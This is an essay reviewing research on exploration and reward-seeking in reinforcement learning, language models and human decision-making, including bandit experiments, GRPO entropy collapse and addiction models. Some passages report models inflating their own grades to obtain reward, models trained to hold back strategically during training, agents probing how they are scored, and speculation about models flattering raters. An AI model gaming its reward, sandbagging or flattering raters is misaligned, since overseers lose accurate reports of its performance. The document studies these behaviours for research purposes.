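Guiomar and colleagues separated skill at choosing tests from skill at drawing conclusions by calculating how often each player would have succeeded with the same tests but perfect conclusions. Extended reasoning cut the loss from faulty conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from badly chosen tests by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions as well as people did, but every model chose tests less well than people. The best strategy in this game is a simple rule, so the models' weaker choice of tests is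 not a failure to look far ahead.

Researchers disagree about where the failure lies. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a "knowing-doing gap". Gemma 2 27B reasoned correctly 87 per cent of the time, but took the greedy action in 58 per cent of those cases.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found no such gap between intention and action in newer reasoning models. The models mentioned exploring in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces and acted on it, but a stronger intention to explore was not associated with more novel or unusual choices. The association became positive when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty. They seem to have been unable to tell which choices would be informative.

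These two findings can both be true, since the models and tasks differ. Either way, a model that writes that it is exploring may not be exploring effectively. DeepSeek-R1 is a milder case, according to *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025). In a game of combining elements, it came close to human performance and seldom repeated old combinations, but its new combinations failed more often than those of people or OpenAI's o1.

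### Training across several attempts

Ordinary training gives a model no credit for a failed attempt that makes the next one easier. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied meta-learning to remove this limit. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, the model writes a note about what went wrong. The task then restarts from the same position, with the note and the earlier attempts in the context window.

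During training, an action in attempt n receives credit for

G = gₙ + δgₙ₊₁ + δ²gₙ₊₂ + …,

where gₙ is the discounted reward from that action to the end of its own attempt, and the later terms are the rewards of the following attempts. The factor δ, which was 0.6 by default, discounts each further attempt. It therefore sets a horizon across episodes, separate from the usual γ within one.

Jiang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, both ways with the same number of attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the strongest ordinary method for comparison.

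| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (online shopping) | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

Extra attempts barely help the ordinarily trained model, which solves 52 per cent of MineSweeper boards on the first attempt and 55 per cent within three. It would solve 89 per cent within three if its attempts were independent and it had the same chance on every board. Part of the gap arises because some boards are harder than others. The model also tends to repeat itself, because ordinary training made its sequences of actions less varied than LaMer did.

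In MineSweeper, LaMer does worse on the first attempt but better overall, as one would expect from an agent that gives up some reward for information. Whether this is worthwhile depends on δ. If we count a success as 1 and ignore discounting within attempts, LaMer's score at δ = 0.6 is 0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.080, or about 0.60, compared with 0.54 for the ordinary model. The two would tie at about δ = 0.36, and the ordinary model is better below that.

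Not all of the gain comes from seeking information. The player sees everything in Sokoban, so a second attempt there helps the model correct a bad plan. A larger δ was not always better, since 0.9 worked well in MineSweeper but 0.6 was best in the other two games.

The ability to learn from attempts carried over to new tasks. In a text-based household world, LaMer solved 81 per cent of tasks that involved cooling an object, a type missing from its training, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training. LaMer's training took about twice as long because the attempts had to run one after another.

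As with RL², the foresight came from the designers, who counted later attempts in the score. Training for reward can also make models explore less. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on bandit problems earned more reward on average than the untrained model, but they more often abandoned the best arm for good. They had learned to commit quickly, which usually worked.

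### How a group of answers produces an update

The second kind of exploration takes place while the weights are changing. Researchers often train language models on maths and coding problems, where a program can check each answer. In a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer gets an "advantage":

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

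The update makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

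If all four answers are wrong or all four are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the reward. The same happens whenever the four rewards are equal, whether each is 0.1 or 0.9. (The standard deviation is then 0 as well, so programmers add a tiny number to it or skip the problem.)

How much the model can learn from a problem therefore depends on which answers it happens to write. If one answer in a hundred is correct, about 7.7 per cent of groups of eight contain at least one correct answer. If one in a million is correct, about 8 groups in a million do. A rare correct answer has a large effect when it appears, with an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one in its group of eight, compared with 0.38 for each correct answer in a group with seven.

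### Why answers become less varied

Researchers usually measure variety as entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the options and p is the probability of each. Entropy is 0 when the model gives one option a probability of 1. For two options, it is 0.69 if they are equally likely, 0.33 if their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0.06 if they are 99% and 1%.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked entropy per token in 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Entropy dropped sharply at the start of training and kept falling towards zero unless they intervened. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

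They found that performance R followed the curve R = −a·eᴴ + b, where H is entropy and a and b depend on the model and the data. On this curve, performance reaches its maximum of b − a when entropy falls to zero. After fitting the curve to the first 36 steps of training for one family of models, they predicted performance over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. They do not claim that the curve always holds, because some researchers had seen other patterns with different models or data.

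A model can lose variety in this way without foreseeing anything. Suppose it gives one of three answers to a problem. It gives A, which is correct, with probability 0.6, B, which is also correct, with probability 0.1, and C, which is wrong, with probability 0.3. In a basic policy-gradient step, averaged over many samples, the score that determines each answer's probability changes by

p × (reward − mean reward).

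The mean reward is 0.7, so the changes are +0.18 for A, +0.03 for B and −0.21 for C. With a learning rate of 1, the new probabilities are 0.675, 0.097 and 0.228. Answer B is correct but becomes less likely, because A was more common at the start and gained more. Entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.83.

This calculation uses only the current probabilities and rewards. It would give the same result for a table of three numbers, which cannot predict or avoid anything.

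If B were the only correct answer, the same step would raise entropy to 0.92. Cui and colleagues show that, in general, entropy falls when likely answers have high advantages and rises when unlikely ones do. A trained model is usually right more often when it is confident, so its entropy mostly falls. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives the same explanation but questions whether entropy directly affects performance.

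Training with random rewards can change how varied a language model's answers are. Many algorithms "clip" each update: they stop pushing a token's probability once it has changed by a set proportion. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token at 1 per cent is pushed no higher than 1.2 per cent, while one at 80 per cent can rise to 96 per cent. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses training with random rewards and proves that, under certain conditions, the limit on increases lowers entropy (a measure of variety) and the limit on decreases raises it. A model cannot foresee random rewards, so foresight cannot explain these changes.

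*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell faster on prompts from the training domain than on others, and that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less well.

Cui and colleagues kept entropy higher by limiting updates on the small share of tokens that contributed most to its fall, and this also improved performance. But higher entropy does not always mean better exploration, and by itself it is no more directed than ε-greedy exploration. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, describes a run without this restriction in which entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated. In other runs, low entropy was useful because the model was concentrating on answers that worked.

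Falling entropy is therefore poor evidence that a model is deliberately avoiding exploration. But deliberate avoidance is possible in principle, since Jang and colleagues reported in April 2026 that researchers could train language models to hold back strategically during reinforcement learning.

### Models that grade themselves

Some reward channels are so close that a model finds them without looking. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in a sentence. They compared three conditions:

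| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them came from what the grade controlled. After Llama was trained on summaries in the Selfgrade condition, its reward was about 0.95, but its outside score was about 0.05, compared with roughly 0.20 in the Control condition. Its grades exceeded the outside score by about 0.92 on average, and by about 0.55 in the Honest condition.

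The second gap shows that the model was overconfident even when grades earned no reward. It may also reflect the outside score, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can be low for a good summary. The difference of 0.37 between the two conditions is therefore better evidence of the reward's effect.

Rewarding models based on their own grades inflated those grades by only about 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is clear. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and exploit the reward at the same time.

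Africa and Ting also prove that, if a top grade always earns 1 and honest work earns at most r < 1 on average, giving the top grade is better by at least 1 − r. This holds for every discount factor, including 0, so an agent that cares only about the next reward has the same incentive as one that plans ahead.

Ordinary exploration is enough to find this strategy because the model only has to write a high number after its answer. If it did so in one round out of twenty at first, it would receive the top reward about 25 times in the 500 rounds of training, even if updates never made high grades more common. In the boat problem, by contrast, the agent must make 20 correct moves in a row to reach the treasure.

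The study therefore does not test whether a model could protect its goals by avoiding the reward channel. To protect them, the model would have to recognise the danger and grade honestly from the first round on. The two models were small, and Africa and Ting warn that more capable ones might inflate their grades even when the grades do not determine the reward, for example to influence whether a company deploys them.

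The results also do not settle whether trained agents pursue reward, since a model that had only learned a habit of writing high grades would produce the same results. Gwern's lever test would help distinguish the two explanations. In this test, researchers reverse the rewards after training, tell the model, and see whether it switches. More capable agents can also become interested in the scoring itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents in a July incident seemed mainly to want to understand how they were scored.

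## Evidence from people

People are the usual example of learners who plan both to explore and not to explore. In laboratory games, they explore more when they have time to use what they learn, although it is less clear that they do so by looking ahead. Many people also refuse drugs that they expect would feel very good. Byrnes cites this to argue that a learner need not pursue every reward it can foresee, but the refusal has several other possible explanations.

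### The horizon task

*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) introduced the standard experiment, the horizon task. A player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. Each pays between 1 and 100 points, with a standard deviation of 8 around an average unknown to the player. The experimenters dictate the first four choices. In some games the player must try one machine once and the other three times, and in others each machine twice. The player then makes either one free choice or six.

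In ordinary bandit experiments, people mostly play the machine that looks better, so they also learn more about it. This makes it hard to separate the effects of expected reward and information on their choices. One experimental design addresses this by controlling what players know before their first free choice, then comparing that choice in short and long games. Information gained from the choice is useful only in the long games.

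Suppose a player starts with no expectations about the machines' averages, makes the first of six free choices, and then stays with whichever machine looks better. By a rough calculation, the less familiar machine is worth choosing first as long as its observed average is no more than about 3.9 points below the other's. With only one free choice, the player should pick the machine with the higher observed average.

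Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration*, describe the first free choice with the formula

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(ΔR + A·ΔI + B) / (√2·σ)]).

ΔR is the left machine's observed average minus the right machine's. ΔI is 1 if the player has tried the left machine less, −1 if they have tried the right one less, and 0 if they have tried both equally. A is a bonus for information, measured in points. σ is the amount of noise in the decision, and B is any preference for the left side.

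The bonus and the noise have different effects. Suppose the less familiar machine's average is 5 points lower and σ is 5. Without a bonus, the player picks it 33 per cent of the time. Doubling the noise raises this to 41 per cent, but no amount of noise can raise it above 50 per cent. With the original noise, a bonus of 8 points raises it to 60 per cent.

Both the bonus and the noise were larger in games with six free choices:

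| Measure | t (45 degrees of freedom) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Information bonus | 6.53 | 0.96 |
| Noise, one machine less familiar | 7.66 | 1.13 |
| Noise, both equally familiar | 5.78 | 0.85 |

The effect size here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the change across the 46 players, which equals t/√46. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

The effect of game length on information seeking has been more consistent than its effect on randomness. In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) tested 236 people and retested 175 of them six weeks later. Players sought more information in long games in both sessions. They also relied less on the observed averages in long games, a sign of more random choice, but only in the first session.

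Individual scores were unstable between sessions. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, information seeking scored 0.30 and the other measure about 0.11. One likely reason is that each score is the difference between two noisy measurements. The horizon task is therefore better evidence about people in general than about how far ahead any particular person plans. In another bandit task, where the average rewards drifted constantly, people avoided uncertain options.

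### Simulating the future or following a rule

An ideal player would average over every possible future, which Feng and colleagues think no brain can do. Wilson, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep exploration as a unifying account of explore-exploit behavior*, propose that people imagine only a few futures but follow each one far ahead. With few simulations, the player's estimates vary a lot, so the choices look random. With more simulations, the player detects the informative option's advantage more reliably but takes longer to decide. The paper reports this tradeoff between speed, randomness and information seeking both across people and within individuals.

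How much people discount delayed rewards also seems to matter. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* compared this discounting with how people play the horizon task. As its title states, discounting correlated only with deliberate information seeking.

However, a player could produce much of this pattern by following a rule such as "try the less familiar option when there is plenty of time". *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* notes that random choice can also come close to optimal performance if the amount of noise is right. Feng and colleagues found that players responded slightly faster in long games, and that their choices were more random mainly because the difference in rewards influenced them less. Neither finding requires a player to imagine any futures. Rats also seek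 information in a version of the task, but unlike people they explore less when the horizon is longer, so information seeking alone is weak evidence of planning.

Slot machines are a poor test of deep exploration because a choice does not affect which options come next. *On the computational principles underlying human exploration* used mazes instead. People started in a room with two doors, which led to rooms with different numbers of further doors. There was no reward, and the instructions were to learn how the rooms were connected. A person who only counted how often they had used the first two doors would use them equally. A person who wanted to try all seven later doors equally often would favour the side with more of them:

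| Later doors on each side | Even use of all seven later doors | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 57% | 51% |
| 5 and 2 | 71% | 55% |
| 6 and 1 | 86% | 57% |

The percentages show how often people chose the side with more doors. Their preference for that side was distinguishable from chance in the last two mazes but not in the first. Among people who explored systematically, the preference weakened when the extra doors were further from the start, much as people discount delayed rewards. People therefore considered later opportunities to explore, but only to a limited extent.

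They may have done so without simulating anything. The paper's model learns from repeated visits how useful each door is for exploration, the way Q-learning learns how much reward an action brings. One reviewer objected that the paper had not tested this model against alternatives and had compared it with people only qualitatively.

### Curiosity as a separate goal

These accounts assume that people explore to earn more later. Peterson and Verstynen (2019), in *A way around the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, reject that assumption and treat exploration purely as a search for information. They argue that information differs from reward because people can share it without losing it and gain nothing from learning the same fact twice. A rat that shares a potato chip, for example, has less left for itself, and a second chip is still worth eating.

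They measure the value of an observation, E, by how much it changes the learner's memory, and propose a simple rule:

explore if E − η > R, and otherwise seek reward.

R is the most recent reward, E is the value of the most recent information, and η is a "boredom threshold". Suppose η is 0.1 and successive observations are worth 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If the last reward was 0, the learner explores after each of the first three observations and stops after the fourth. If the last reward was 1, it goes straight back to seeking reward. The rule is greedy because the learner compares only the latest values and never works out what the information could be used for.

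Peterson and Verstynen tested the rule in simulations of four bandit problems, one with 121 arms. The rule earned about as much as standard methods on most of the problems, and more when rewards were rare. They also report almost no regret, but this cannot be the usual measure, because an agent must lose some reward to find out which of 121 arms is best. Their proof that the rule is optimal assumes, among other things, that rewards are either 0 or 1 and are never certain. A later version, *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma* (2021), describes the aim of exploration as learning for its own sake.

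Animals do explore when they have no reason to expect a reward, as the people in the mazes did. But the horizon task is difficult for the theory to explain, because the rule contains no term for the number of choices left and so predicts the same first free choice in short and long games. People could lower their boredom threshold in longer games, but they would then be taking the future into account after all. People have also kept exploring a random, unrewarded part of an experimental environment, whereas Peterson and Verstynen give no value to information that a learner cannot learn from.

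It is even harder for the theory to explain why people deliberately avoid some experiences. In the theory, information never has negative value, even if the consequences turn out to be bad, and Peterson and Verstynen prove that their exploring policy visits every state at least once. Someone who has never tried heroin would learn a lot from trying it. Under the rule, they would refuse only while their current rewards were worth more than that information. Curiosity may well be a separate motive, but people seem able to override it because of what they expect to happen later.

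### Whether to try an addictive drug

*Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) models people as calculating whether to take an addictive drug. In the model, a person's enjoyment of the drug depends partly on how much they have consumed in the past. Gruber and Köszegi (2001) explain that these people foresee the addiction and may start anyway, because they expect the benefits to exceed the costs.

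Orphanides and Zervos (1995), in *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret*, add uncertainty about how much a drug would harm a particular person. The drug harms some people more than others, and people start with beliefs about their own susceptibility. They can improve these beliefs by consuming the drug, but doing so also risks harm.

Suppose a lifetime of occasional use is worth 20 to someone who is not prone to addiction, and addiction costs a prone person 100. If p is the probability that a person gives to being prone, trying the drug is worth

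20(1 − p) − 100p = 20 − 120p.

Trying the drug is worthwhile if p is below 1/6, or about 17 per cent. A person who puts p at 5 per cent expects to gain 14 and tries it. A person who puts p at 30 per cent expects to lose 16 and refuses. If the person who refuses is not prone, they never find out, like the seller who settles on the wrong price.

A person who starts using can still learn in time to stop. Suppose a craving follows 80 per cent of uses in prone people and 20 per cent in others, so each craving multiplies the odds of being prone by four. Suppose also, for simplicity, that people apply the same 17 per cent limit before every use. Someone who initially puts their chance of being prone at 5 per cent reaches 17.4 per cent after one craving and stops. Someone who initially puts it at 1 per cent reaches only 14 per cent after two cravings and stops after the third, at 39 per cent. If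 three uses are enough to cause dependence in a prone person, the second person has stopped too late.

The model therefore predicts that the people most at risk are those who are prone to addiction but believe that "it could not happen to them", as Orphanides and Zervos put it in a 1992 working paper on the same theory. These people later regret both their drug use and their original estimate of the danger, even though each decision was the best one given what they believed at the time.

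But Orphanides and Zervos assume that preferences are stable, so the person in their model refuses because addiction would be bad by an unchanging standard, not to protect their goals. Addiction is a trap in the earlier sense, and the person behaves like a Bayesian planner.

A later model comes closer to Byrnes's argument. *Myopia and Addictive Behaviour* (Orphanides and Zervos, 1998) assumes that past consumption makes a person discount the future more heavily. For example, if a person's yearly discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.6, a benefit ten years away keeps 0.6 per cent of its weight instead of 60 per cent. Someone with a long-term project would have good reason to avoid consumption that would make them stop caring about it. However, the model still uses a single consistent calculation for the person's whole life.

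Real people are often less consistent. Some take disulfiram, which makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, to stop themselves from drinking later. A person who makes consistent plans and expects to follow them has no reason to do this. They are clearly acting against wants they expect to have, but they have usually developed those wants already, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about why someone would refuse to try something for the first time.

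To test the 1995 model, researchers could ask people who have never tried a drug how prone to addiction they think they are, and then record who tries it. The model predicts that people who think they are at low risk are more likely to start. This result would support the claim that beliefs about risk affect whether people start, but it would not show whether those who abstained feared poor health or a change in what they want.

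### Simpler reasons for refusing

Many people refuse drugs for reasons that have little to do with how the drugs might change them. They may face legal punishment or disapproval from friends and family. These consequences make trying a drug less attractive even to someone who thinks only a few days ahead. Some people never seriously consider trying a drug because nobody around them uses it.

Fear can also stop people from trying an action, even when they haven't planned ahead. Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, studies learned reflexes that make people withdraw from things they associate with harm. These reflexes can conflict with what people have learned about the results of their actions. They make learning safer but less efficient, because someone who always withdraws gets little evidence that the danger has passed. Mahajan suggests that the reflex should have more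 influence when outcomes are uncertain, and reports a basic virtual reality test of this idea. Similarly, people with chronic pain may get too little information to learn that an injury has healed.

Mental effort is another reason people may choose not to explore. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* found that people generally chose uncertain options, but preferred familiar ones when they were most uncertain overall. This made their decisions faster and did not impair their learning. A person in an unfamiliar situation may therefore decline a new experience because they already have enough to think about.

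These explanations predict different reactions to a change in the offer:

| Reason for refusing | Change that should make the person more willing |
|---|---|
| Law or disapproval | The drug becomes legal and friends approve |
| Learned fear | The person repeatedly encounters the drug without harm |
| Mental effort | The choice comes at a calmer time |
| Expected harm | The drug is harmless, with a free supply for life |
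| Goal protection | Any change in what the person wants disappears by the next day |

The last change might also persuade someone who fears only the harm of addiction, so researchers would need to compare it with the offer of a harmless supply for life. A person who refuses that supply but accepts a drug whose effects on their wants wear off is probably protecting their goals. Running this experiment with heroin would be unethical, but researchers could use a very absorbing phone game and vary whether it deletes itself after a day.

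### How far the drug analogy extends to artificial agents

Byrnes believes that reinforcement learning in the brain can explain why people do not want cocaine. One critic concludes from the same fact that reinforcement learning within a lifetime cannot be the whole explanation. The critic argues that evolution made people care about the real world, over a much longer learning process in which individuals who made fatal mistakes left no descendants. On this view, an artificial agent without that history would be drawn to wireheading.

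Byrnes agrees that evolution contributes, but thinks it does so partly through reinforcement learning. For example, people have an innate fear of heights, and they learn from this fear to avoid cliffs in flexible ways. Evolution is also unlikely to have produced a specific aversion to purified cocaine, which has existed for less than two centuries. But it could have given people their reasons for refusing cocaine, such as love for their children. In that case, the example shows that a learner can protect goals it already has, but designers would need some other way to give an artificial agent those goals.

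The critic also thinks a good result would depend on a delicate balance. If people train an agent by pressing a reward button, a simple agent might enjoy videos of the button, a more capable one might care about the button itself, and a still more capable one might notice the wire behind it and care about that instead. Byrnes replies that watching a video would bring no reward, so an agent that keeps learning would lose interest in it. He also argues that understanding the wire would not make the agent want to short-circuit it, just as people do not become addicted to a drug by studying how it works.

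This is a good reply to the idea that knowing about a reward automatically creates a desire for it. But people sometimes try a drug because others have told them how enjoyable it is, so predicted pleasure has some influence before they first take it. People seem to combine predicted reward with their present values. In the earlier fruit example, even a small weight on predicted reward made the planner taste the blueberry.

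The drug example also fits the earlier suggestion that people are more like Bayesian planners than simple reinforcement learners. If so, the analogy applies to artificial agents that can reason about their own learning, whatever algorithm trained them, but not to reinforcement learners in general.

People can usually choose whether to take a drug, and they can also learn about addiction from people who are already addicted. An agent in training may lack both advantages. A language model can learn about reward hacking from text, but its designers choose its training tasks, and its answers are partly random. An agent that learns only from its own trials has no such warning before the first one, which may already change its preferences.

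The analogy also works better for some rewards than for others. Cocaine is a well-known danger, and a person can avoid it by refusing a few offers. Sugary food and absorbing phone apps are much harder to avoid, and many people who would never try cocaine have eating or phone habits they regret. An agent that resembled people in this way might refuse to seize control of its reward signal but still gradually learn to flatter the people who rate its answers.
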